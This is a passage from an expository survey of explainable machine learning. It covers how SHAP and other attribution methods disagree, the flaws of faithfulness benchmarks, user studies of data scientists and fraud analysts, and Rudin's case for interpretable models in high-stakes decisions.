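This kind of disagreement is error, because the interventional Shapley values are fixed for a given model, applicant and full set of reference data, and each run only estimates them. The borrower data have ten features, so the budget of 1,024 subsets was enough to cover every combination. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the small reference sample, although Hwang and colleagues caution that they could not isolate every source of randomness.

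An analyst can miss disagreement between runs by using the wrong measure. Hwang and colleagues set a threshold for each measure of disagreement using simulated random explanations. Almost no pairs of runs exceeded the threshold for the overall distance between the SHAP values, but on the borrower data, 49% exceeded the threshold for changes in the top three features. If two features have values of 0.051 and 0.050, a shift of only 0.002 can swap their order.

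Stable results can also be wrong. Replacing the reference data with a few cluster averages made the results of repeated runs much more similar to each other, but less similar to the result for the full data. For a decision tree on the borrower data, 89% of the explanations based on cluster averages exceeded the top-three threshold when compared with the full-data result, against 6% of those based on random samples. More runs would not correct the difference, because the cluster averages define a different comparison.

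### Different encodings of one feature

Data scientists often group ages into bands or split a category into several yes-or-no columns. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe one person in US census data for whom age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. When they grouped age into 12 bands for the explanation and left the model unchanged, age's weight fell to 0.37 and it dropped to fifth place.

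Both rankings may have been calculated correctly. The second explanation used a typical age for each band, so it measured how the model responded to coarser information. Reporting fifth place as the importance of the person's exact age would be a mistake.

In another experiment, with the model retrained for each encoding, the rank of age moved by as much as 20 places. Some of that movement may be a real change in the model, because a model given only age bands has less information about age.

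Splitting a category across several columns causes a different problem. If a medical model has one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", an explanation may attribute a patient's low risk to both, although they record the same fact. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the values of all the columns for race before judging its importance. Comparing a single column from one explanation with a whole category from another would create a disagreement that has nothing to do with the model.

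### Equally accurate models

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP feature rankings for cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

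The gap between these averages may overstate the effect of model type, because the logistic regression was also less accurate (79%, against about 82% for the others) and Thackshanaramana explained it with KernelSHAP but the tree-based models with TreeSHAP. A correlation of 0.68 still indicates considerable disagreement among the tree-based models.

These differences can change the result of an audit. For 200 people on whose income class both models agreed, a tree-based model relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor who checks whether sex is among the top three features would flag only the logistic regression. That may be the right result, since the models are different. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations of equally good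 models should differ when the models decide differently and match when they decide in the same way. It would be a mistake, though, to treat either model's ranking as a fact about what determines income.

Disagreement also depends on how people build the models. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, tested AutoGluon and H2O, two tools that train and select models automatically, on 28 datasets. For each dataset, they found the feature that the most near-best models ranked among their most important, and recorded how many of the models did not. With AutoGluon, the typical result was close to zero when they included only models scoring very near the best. H2O's models disagreed much more.

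A result of zero means that all the models share one top feature, but they can still disagree about the rest. The two tools also calculated importance differently for some models, which may explain part of the gap. For images, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that networks with different random starting weights often had markedly different heatmaps even when they predicted the same class.

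All this freedom lets a developer present a flattering explanation of an unfair model.

### Four steps before reporting a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating a disagreement between two methods:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output in the same units. One may explain a probability and the other its log-odds, or one may score whole categories and the other single columns.
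2. Compare the value functions and baselines, which determine what a missing feature means.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a much larger sample or more steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks have not found a difference that could explain it.

In the risk-score example, suppose a typical applicant has no late payments and eight open accounts. SHAP with this applicant as its reference gives 2 points to late payments and 1 to open accounts, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 2 and 5. The second check shows that the baselines differ. If the analyst uses the typical applicant as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, it also gives 2 and 1. Repeated SHAP runs on the borrower data would usually fail the third check instead.

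Even a disagreement that passes all four steps does not prove that either method is wrong. Take the model $f = x_1 x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together, and SHAP switches them on one after the other:

$$\text{IG: } \left(\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha,\ \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha\right) = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right), \qquad \text{SHAP: } \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).$$

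The output, units and baseline are the same, and both calculations are exact. Sarpong and Commey state elsewhere that a fair comparison also needs the same path from the baseline to the input, but the four steps omit this. An analyst should add it to the second check. The protocol also assumes a single model, so it cannot resolve disagreements between equally accurate models.

### Scores for choosing the best method

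Researchers have developed scores to measure which method is most faithful. In a deletion test, they replace features with a neutral value, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and record how fast the prediction falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred input, restore the features in the same order, and record how fast the prediction rises. A faster change counts as better in both tests. The score is the area under the curve of the prediction plotted against the share of features replaced or restored.

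The choice of neutral value can determine which method scores best. The table shows a deletion test on the applicant with a risk score of 7.

| Neutral value | Late payments removed first (SHAP's order) | Open accounts removed first (Integrated Gradients' order) | Faster fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7, 5, 0 | 7, 2, 0 | Integrated Gradients |
| Typical applicant | 7, 5, 4 | 7, 6, 4 | SHAP |

Each method scores best on the test that uses its own baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for linear models in general. Filling in zeros makes Integrated Gradients one of the best possible methods, while adding random noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. They also tested more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably with the choice of neutral value.

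The insertion ranking was more stable, but not for a good reason. The test starts from a blank or heavily distorted image, unlike anything in the training data, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score came from steps where the images were still very unnatural. The test therefore rewards methods that quickly make the image look normal to the network, even if they miss the features that determined the original prediction. Picard and colleagues propose starting from a neutral image designed for each network, which reduces the problem.

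Retraining tests avoid unnatural inputs. ROAR (remove and retrain), the best-known of these tests, deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest in each example and trains a new model on what remains. It then compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting features at random. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that many popular methods did no better than random in the original ROAR experiments, and that the ranking of the methods varied between datasets.

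But ROAR tests a retrained model, not the original. For the lender's model that uses income and ignores the matching postcode index, an explanation that gives all the credit to income is correct. When the researcher deletes income and retrains, the new model can use the postcode index without losing accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test.

Infidelity measures how well an attribution $\phi$ predicts the effect of changing the input by an amount $I$:

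$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

In the risk-score example, the plain gradient gets a perfect quality score of zero. Integrated Gradients, which did best on the deletion test with zeros, does badly here because the value of 5 it assigns to open accounts implies that closing one account would lower the risk score by 5 points instead of 0.5. Whether the quality score measures the effect of small or large changes depends on which changes the researcher includes.

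Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method that gave every applicant the same feature ranking would be perfectly stable but would provide no information specific to any applicant's case.

These scores often conflict. In tests on image segmentation, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that one method scored best on deletion, another on insertion and a third on stability. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines the same problem for tabular data. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) reports that method rankings also differ between models and datasets, and that an earlier attempt to make rankings more consistent did no better than simple alternatives.

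Some benchmarks combine many results before ranking methods. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) averages each method's results over several datasets and models, which reduces the influence of any one of them. But when the scores measure different things, users cannot answer their particular questions from the average. Developers can also optimise a method for specific tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this for the insertion and deletion tests, so a high score on them is weak evidence that its method would do well on others. A benchmark can help an analyst choose a method only if its test matches the analyst's question.

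### Reporting the uncertainty

Because SHAP results can vary between runs, Hwang, Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure and summarising how the feature ranks change, instead of presenting one run as the explanation. A lender might report that late payments ranked first in 14 of 20 runs and open accounts in the other six. One pass over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower, so repeating the calculation for one refused applicant is practical. A larger reference sample should also reduce the variation.

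To compare explanations of the same case from equally accurate models, Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between them and treating none as definitive if the average is below 0.5. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this rule has no statistical guarantee. It is useful for someone who is still choosing a model or wants to learn about the data. But an applicant who was refused a loan needs to know why the lender's model led to the refusal, and that explanation is not wrong just because the explanations for models the lender did not use are different.

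Scientists who use SHAP to rank features over a whole population can now calculate confidence intervals. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, provide them for two common measures of global importance, the average absolute SHAP value and the average squared one:

$$\theta_1 = \mathbb{E}\,|\phi_a(X)|, \qquad \theta_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_a(X)^2\big].$$

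Here $\phi_a$ is the Shapley value of feature $a$ for the true average outcome given the features, which the researcher must estimate from data. Using a trained model's predictions in its place would generally bias the result, so Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that correct for errors in the estimated outcome and Shapley values. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the usual theory fails, so they replace it with a smooth curve that gets closer to the absolute value as the sample grows.

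These intervals do not apply to one applicant's explanation, or to the importance of a feature in a particular lender's model. They assume that the feature combinations SHAP creates could occur in the data, which is false if a postcode index always matches income. They cover only the uncertainty from limited data, so a narrow interval does not show that the interventional value function suits the question, or that an important feature is related to the outcome and is not just a suppressor.

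## How data scientists and published studies use explanations

People can misread even an accurate and stable explanation. Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly serve engineers, so several research groups have watched data scientists use them. These studies are fairly small and use artificial tasks, but some include planted faults or a control group, which makes mistakes easier to recognise. Reviews of published papers count how often researchers use explanations, and for what purpose.

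### Six problems in a table of incomes

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built those problems into a practical exercise. Eleven data scientists each received a notebook with US census data from 1994, a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000, and plots explaining the model. Six saw plots of a GAM, and the other five saw SHAP plots for a model made of many decision trees.

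For one of the problems, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. As a result, the model's predictions jumped at age 38.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | 10% of high earners had their age set to 38 | 4 |
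| Duplicate categories | Federal workers appeared under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education appeared twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly hours came in bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few cases | A question asked how to improve the model by looking at 20 of its errors | 8 |

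Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as a success. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Most of the successes came from the last two problems, which an experienced data scientist could probably spot without studying the plots. Participants noticed the other four, which were faults in the data, 11 times out of a possible 44.

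Some participants explained the faults away. One saw the jump at age 38 and concluded that it "makes sense" without knowing the reason for it. Another ran a statistical test on the average ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest confidence rating. But the test used the same altered ages, so the agreement was not evidence that the ages were correct. Several participants trusted the software because it is public and popular. Two participants instead used the plots too little, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse.

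Every participant had plots to look at, so this exercise cannot show whether the plots helped them or made them less careful.

### Plots with the wrong feature names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. For 97 of them, they rearranged the feature names in the plots so that the least important features seemed most important, and vice versa. They wanted to know whether people respond to what a plot shows or are reassured just by having one.

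| Outcome | Effect of wrong names | GAM plots compared with SHAP plots |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plots correctly | No clear difference | Better with GAM plots |
| Confidence in one's own understanding | No clear difference | Higher with GAM plots |
| Confidence that the explanations are reasonable | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Confidence that the model is reasonable | Lower | Lower with GAM plots, but only when the names were wrong |
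| Rating of the model's readiness for deployment | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The wrong names made people doubt the model, but this doubt did not clearly affect their deployment ratings. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants considered the model ready to deploy. Many cited intuition or good performance figures, much as the testers in Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study judged models mainly by their predictions. Each of the four groups had only about 50 people, so the survey could have missed a small drop in the ratings.

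When Kaur and colleagues asked participants to describe the plots' score axis, at most 5.6% described it accurately for any type of plot. About half did not understand it, and these participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. In the earlier credit example, this mistake would mean reading the 14 points for late payments as a 14% risk of default.

The advantage of the GAM plots is harder to interpret. The SHAP software could not compute explanations for the GAM in a reasonable time, so the two sets of plots describe different models, though about equally accurate ones. The plots also look different. The result therefore favours one software package over the other, but does not show that people find Shapley values harder to understand than GAM curves. It is still useful to a team choosing between the two packages.

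Participants with more machine learning experience were slightly less confident in the model. The correlation was −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with two months of experience worried about the jump around age 38, while another with four years saw no warning signs.

### Ready-made plots and slower work

Unlike the first exercise, a later experiment included a comparison group without ready-made explanations. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) divided 119 practitioners into five groups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the income data and a model. The comparison group had an ordinary notebook, two groups had GAM or SHAP plots, and the other two had interactive tools that let them explore explanations by clicking and changing values.

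| Group | Correct answers | Average time for the five questions | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 minutes | 3.1 |
| GAM plots | 44% | 3.9 minutes | 1.4 |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 1.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 minutes | 3.2 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 3.5 |

The groups with explanations answered far faster and scored 15 to 18 percentage points lower. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. People quickly find a plausible answer in a finished plot and stop looking.

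The four groups with explanations scored barely better than chance. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so someone choosing at random would average 40%.

But the researchers wrote some of the wrong options to tempt people who only glanced at a plot or relied on common assumptions about income. One such option was that the model predicted a low income because the person had never married. The scores therefore show that hasty readers fall for plausible answers, but they are a poor guide to how often practitioners make mistakes at work.

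The comparison group also had some access to explanations. Its notebook included code for basic importance scores, and its hints included a link to an explanation tool and a plot for at least one question. Participants in this group read documentation and wrote code much more often than the others. The experiment is evidence that people think harder when they have to produce or look for an explanation themselves, but it does not show that they would do better with no explanations.

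In Kaur and colleagues' study, participants found interactive tools tiring, used about as many hints as the comparison group, and scored no higher than people with static plots. The researchers had hoped the tools would encourage people to think more carefully. One participant said the What-If Tool had so many colours, words and switches that getting any insight from it felt like a burden.

In this experiment, people who answered more questions correctly tended to be less confident in their answers, with a correlation of −0.25. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who were more confident that they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. The two results may be compatible. The survey questions tested whether people could read a value or ranking from a plot, while several of the experiment's questions required a judgement about the model, and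 a person can read a plot correctly but still misjudge the model.

Experience helped little here too. More experienced people were slightly less likely to choose the answer that looked most obvious in the plot, but no less likely to settle for a plausible answer in general.

### How experts and novices rely on SHAP

Multiple-choice scores show little about how people reach their answers. So in *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices think aloud while they used SHAP to study a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Participants then answered ten questions about the model's outputs, and novices got 80.9% right, compared with 74.2% for experts.

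This does not show that novices are better at the task. The gap is less than one question out of ten, and individual scores varied widely within both groups. Given that variation, the true difference could plausibly range from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices'. The questions were also easier for people who had studied the plots closely, as the novices had. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were young.

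The differences in working habits are more informative. Experts usually began by considering the purpose of the data and forming a hypothesis. They examined one plot of each kind, skimmed the rest, and often ran their own code instead of relying on SHAP. Novices went through the plots one by one and returned to them before answering, but did not use other methods to check them against the data.

Each habit led to different mistakes. Several experts noticed signs that the model had fitted unusual cases too closely, blamed SHAP, and took this as a reason to ignore the plots. Only two realised that SHAP had helped reveal a problem in the data or the model. Some also stopped consulting the plots after forming a first impression.

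Novices tended to accept SHAP's output as true, even about the passengers themselves. One said of older passengers that age was "probably a factor of why they didn't make onto the lifeboat". This novice mistook an attribution for a cause, but we can't judge from one remark how common the mistake is.

Naqvi and colleagues suggest that mixed teams could benefit from both habits, for instance if each member writes down an interpretation before the group discusses it. They observed people working alone, so this idea still needs testing.

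Naqvi and colleagues had recruitment problems that other online studies could also face. Their first call on public forums brought 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most of these respondents knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the session. The researchers discarded this round and recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts.

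Kaur and colleagues' two online studies relied on participants to rate their own experience. The researchers dropped 56 of the 253 responses to the 2020 survey because the text was repetitive or meaningless, and seven from the 2024 experiment for similar reasons. Some of the remaining participants may have known less than they claimed, which would make practitioners look more confused than they are. The eleven data scientists in the exercise are less likely to have overstated what they knew, because the researchers recruited them within a technology company and met them in person.

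### Fraud analysts and eight versions of Shapley values

Data scientists can take time to investigate a model, but fraud analysts have to decide one case after another. *How can I choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method with fraud analysts on real transactions. The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation as well recovered only part of the loss.

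*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested eight versions of Shapley values that differ in their value functions and baselines. Most of the team works at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets. The screen layout stayed the same, and for comparison, some cases came without an explanation.

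None of the eight versions reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but three clearly raised participants' confidence. With those three, the odds that a participant reported a higher level of confidence were about 1.5 to 1.6 times the odds without an explanation. Participants rated explanations that used zero as the baseline as especially confusing.

The study found no improvement in accuracy, but it does not rule out moderate effects in either direction, including a useful benefit from a particular version. For the version with the best result, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, but the reported error implies a range from about 0.8 to 1.7. If analysts were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, that range means they could be right in about 77% to 87% with one.

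The rise in confidence is more worrying because participants may have seen explanations that gave the wrong main reason, even by the method's own standard. To get results quickly, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the Shapley values. For two of the three versions that raised confidence, these predictions matched a slower, more precise calculation on the most important feature in only 63% and 53% of cases, on average across datasets and models.

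Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. To confirm it, they would have to show that explanations make people follow the model more often when it is wrong. But extra confidence without extra accuracy is a problem in itself, for instance if a bank sends a second reviewer only the cases that analysts feel unsure about.

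The study also checked whether standard quality scores predict what users think of an explanation. None of the scores, including those from deletion and insertion tests, correlated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot replace tests with users. This is right if the goal is to learn whether an explanation helps people. But a faithfulness score is supposed to measure agreement with the model, and an accurate explanation may well make an analyst less confident, for example by showing that the model relies on something irrelevant. A score can therefore fail to predict confidence and still measure faithfulness well.

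### Explanations in studies of kidney disease

Most published work on explanations does not test them with people, as the 2025 paper *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* found. Readers of a typical paper that calls a model explainable therefore have only the researchers' word that the explanation helps anyone. Still, Kaur and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 100 papers from 2018 to 2021 that tested AI outputs and explanations with people making decisions.

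*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies that used machine learning to detect chronic kidney disease or predict its course. Only 16 reported an explanation method, and seven of these used SHAP, two of them alongside LIME. None of the 16 thoroughly tested its explanations with clinicians. Two other studies compared a model's performance with the judgement of clinicians or experts, but neither used an explanation method.

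These numbers measure neglect more than misuse, because a study without an explanation cannot misread one. They may also overstate the neglect, because at least 34 of the 169 studies tried logistic regression, which people can often interpret without a separate method, and most of those studies are not among the 16.

Of the 169 studies, 122 used models to detect disease that patients already had, and Suleiman and colleagues note that explanations for such models often pick out features like creatinine. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Doctors already use its level to estimate kidney function and diagnose the disease, so a model that relies on it largely reproduces their method.

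If a paper presented this SHAP ranking as a list of risk factors, readers might think high creatinine causes kidney disease, when it is a sign that the kidneys are already failing. They might also expect a treatment that lowers creatinine to protect the kidneys.

Agreement between papers would not make such conclusions more reliable, because sixty of the studies used the same public dataset of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. If ten of these studies all ranked creatinine first, their rankings would still be based on the same patients.

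Explanations could be more informative in the 46 studies that predicted a later outcome, because the measurements came before the event. A feature that helps to predict kidney failure in five years may be an early warning, though not necessarily a cause. Suleiman and colleagues judged 164 of the 169 studies to have a high risk of bias in how they evaluated their models. Readers can learn little about patients from an explanation of a badly tested model, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model.

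### Explanations as a source of scientific hypotheses

In other fields, researchers use explanations to propose new hypotheses about nature. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is. They searched a database for articles that mention both explanation methods and a scientific field, and found 1,151. They used a language model to read the abstracts and select those that seemed to use explanations this way. It selected 111, and they confirmed 56 by hand, or 4.9% of the 1,151. SHAP was the method used in 39 of the 56.

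The true share is probably higher, since the language model may have missed relevant articles. Rawal and colleagues say it could be as high as 49%, but that would require the language model to have been wrong about roughly half of the articles it rejected, and they offer no evidence for this. If it missed half of all the relevant articles, there would be about 112, or just under 10%. The proportion that used SHAP may be too high, because "SHAP" was the only method name in the search terms.

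Researchers can use an explanation to propose a hypothesis if someone then tests the hypothesis with other evidence, but treating the ranking itself as the evidence is misuse. Neither this count nor the kidney review measures how often researchers make this mistake, so the examples of causal misreading here are only anecdotal evidence about published practice.

Rawal and colleagues show how explanations can mislead scientists. They altered a diabetes dataset so that age no longer correlated with diabetes, then trained a logistic regression on it. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance, so a scientist looking for risk factors could have wrongly included it. Rawal and colleagues' proposed method gave age almost no importance.

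This test favours their method, which scores a feature by how well the feature predicts the model's output on real data. SHAP may have described the model correctly, as it does with suppressors, and age could still matter when combined with other features.

The Markup, a news organisation, published a SHAP ranking as evidence in its investigation of whether Amazon favours its own products in search results. Its journalists had no access to Amazon's system, so they trained a model to imitate it and explained that model with SHAP. The most important feature was whether the product belonged to an Amazon brand, followed by product reviews.

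Rawal and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other models that were at least as accurate. The Amazon brand ranked first in every model, so the main finding held. The order of the lower-ranked features changed, however, and product reviews did not always come second. Rawal and colleagues argue that Amazon could use these changes to contest the audit.

Given two products, all five models identified the one that Amazon had ranked higher only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a stable ranking of factors from such models could therefore miss much of what determines Amazon's results.

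## Guidance on choosing a method for a question, a model and a dataset

Before choosing an interpretation method, a team has to decide whether to build a model that needs one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole, teams should build inherently interpretable models rather than rely on post hoc explanations.

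### Rudin's argument for readable models

The argument has three main premises:

1. An explanation of a black box is never completely faithful. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and throw the model away.
2. People cannot tell which explanations are wrong. If an explanation method agrees with the model in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, so nobody can rely on any of them.
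3. On data with meaningful features, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.

If all three hold, a black box with an explanation adds risk and brings no benefit.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions from features the model does not use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

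For the third premise, she points to a list of three rules that predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs over 130 inputs. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) contain at least one mistake.

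In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted default as well as the black boxes did. In a project on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved predictions significantly. Rudin worked on both projects, so they are not a representative sample.

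Rudin also offers a theory for why we can expect accurate, readable models to exist. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are about equally accurate, and the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. The theory does not guarantee a readable model for any particular dataset.

The first premise is true of stand-in models such as LIME, but it does not apply to every explanation. A partial dependence plot, for example, correctly summarizes one aspect of a model and is not meant to replace it. Rudin accepts that many methods compute useful summaries and suggests calling them "summary statistics" or "trends". But a summary can still leave out too much. Rudin shows a dog photograph whose heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute".

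Rudin concedes that readable models take more work. Finding the best short rule list is computationally hard, and someone with domain knowledge has to decide what counts as readable. But she argues that when the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. Another obstacle is that companies can hardly charge for a three-line rule, and she sees no solution to this except policy. She suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least making companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

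A supposedly readable model can also be hard to understand. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that GAMs with added terms for pairs of features often have curves too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey read GAM plots more accurately than SHAP plots, but many still misunderstood the score axis.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

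Evidence on tabular data only partly supports the third premise. Molnar and colleagues cite studies in which logistic regression did as well as more complex models at predicting heart disease and abnormal fetal growth. They also cite a comparison in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though the remaining difference may matter.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, but worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, so a GAM that matches a neural network may still perform worse than the best black-box model.

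*XNNTab* (2025) found a gap of this kind. Its new neural network, which uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable, did better than existing interpretable models on nearly all datasets. On two of the datasets where it did better, it only matched XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, so the existing interpretable models were less accurate than XGBoost there.

The best interpretable model also depends on the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs built from small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually ranked highest for predicting numbers. For predicting classes, such as default or no default, no ranking held across datasets. A lender that tries only logistic regression may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using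 a readable model.

Koike reports that much simpler curves for pairs of features were about as accurate as standard GAMs on six benchmarks and came close to GAMs with unrestricted pair terms. Simplifying a model until people can read it may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, though six datasets are a small test.

The performance gap between interpretable and black-box models varies, so a team has to measure it on its own data. Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with a linear model or a small tree, then trying a GAM, and using a black box only if the gain is statistically significant and large enough to matter. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, tree-based models were right about 82% of the time and logistic regression 79%, or 30 more correct decisions per thousand for the tree-based models. A lender can weigh those 30 decisions against the benefit of a model that its staff can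 check.

### Selecting by stakes, purpose and accuracy

Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, agree that high-stakes decisions call for highly interpretable models, but would also use explanations. For example, a bank could train a single decision tree and add Shapley values for each applicant. Two of the three worked at H2O.ai, a company that sells machine-learning software with explanation features.

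They also recommend using explanations to understand a model and other tests to decide whether to trust it. They trained boosted trees on credit card data, and SHAP correctly showed that the model relied heavily on each customer's latest repayment status. This reliance seems reasonable, and only an analysis of the model's errors showed that it was excessive. The model often missed defaults by customers who had just paid on time, and wrongly predicted default for customers who had just paid late.

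Molnar and colleagues base the choice of method on the analyst's purpose. They want analysts to state in detail what they hope to learn before running any method, and then to check whether the model and data allow it. The table lists some of their checks and remedies.

| Check | Remedy if there is a problem |
|---|---|
| Does the model predict well on new data? | Improve the model before using it to learn about the world |
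| Do features depend on one another, perhaps in ways that a linear correlation misses? | Interpret them together, or use a conditional method and state that it has a different meaning |
| Do the separate curves behind a partial dependence plot differ? | Show the separate curves, or plot two features at once |
| Does the result change with a new sample or a refitted model? | Report the range |
| Are there too many features to read? | Group them first, as researchers did with 1,821 smartphone measurements |

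To illustrate the first check, they simulated data from a known formula, $Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus noise, and fitted three models. Linear regression had large errors even on its training data, and its partial dependence plots were straight lines that missed the true curve. A random forest had small errors on the training data but much larger ones on new data, and its plots were jagged. A support vector machine, which can fit smooth curves, predicted well on both, and its plots were closest to the true ones. An analyst who looked only at the plots would not know which model's to believe. The jagged plots do describe the forest, so a validator checking that forest may still need them.

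In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) tried to base the choice of interpretation method on the model's accuracy. For 25 classification datasets, they reduced the training data to make the models less accurate and drew 200 random samples at each size. They then compared the feature rankings from eight combinations of model and interpretation method.

Liu and Udell found that boosted trees with SHAP gave the most consistent rankings when accuracy was low. When accuracy was high, the coefficients of a logistic regression were the most consistent for the model as a whole. They therefore recommend simple methods for data that every model predicts well, and boosted trees with SHAP for data that no model predicts well.

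Their evidence does not establish that these rankings are correct. Because the true ranking is unknown, they measured how similar the rankings were across samples and how often the top three features matched the most common top three. They justify the second measure by noting that

$$P(\text{ranking is true}) \le P(\text{ranking is the most common one}).$$

But the right-hand side can be 90% while the left-hand side is zero. An analyst can conclude from the experiment that SHAP rankings of boosted trees are fairly repeatable when accuracy is low, but Molnar and colleagues' example is a warning against using such models to learn about the world.

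### Selecting by audience

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2019) presents a small decision tree for choosing a method. Users choose whether they want a fixed explanation or a dialogue, whether to explain the data or the model, and whether to explain a single prediction or the whole model. They then choose between a readable model and a post hoc method, and decide what form the explanation should take, such as features or similar cases.

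Arya and colleagues work through a loan application with three people:

- A loan officer who wants to check an approval looks at similar applicants whom the lender also approved.
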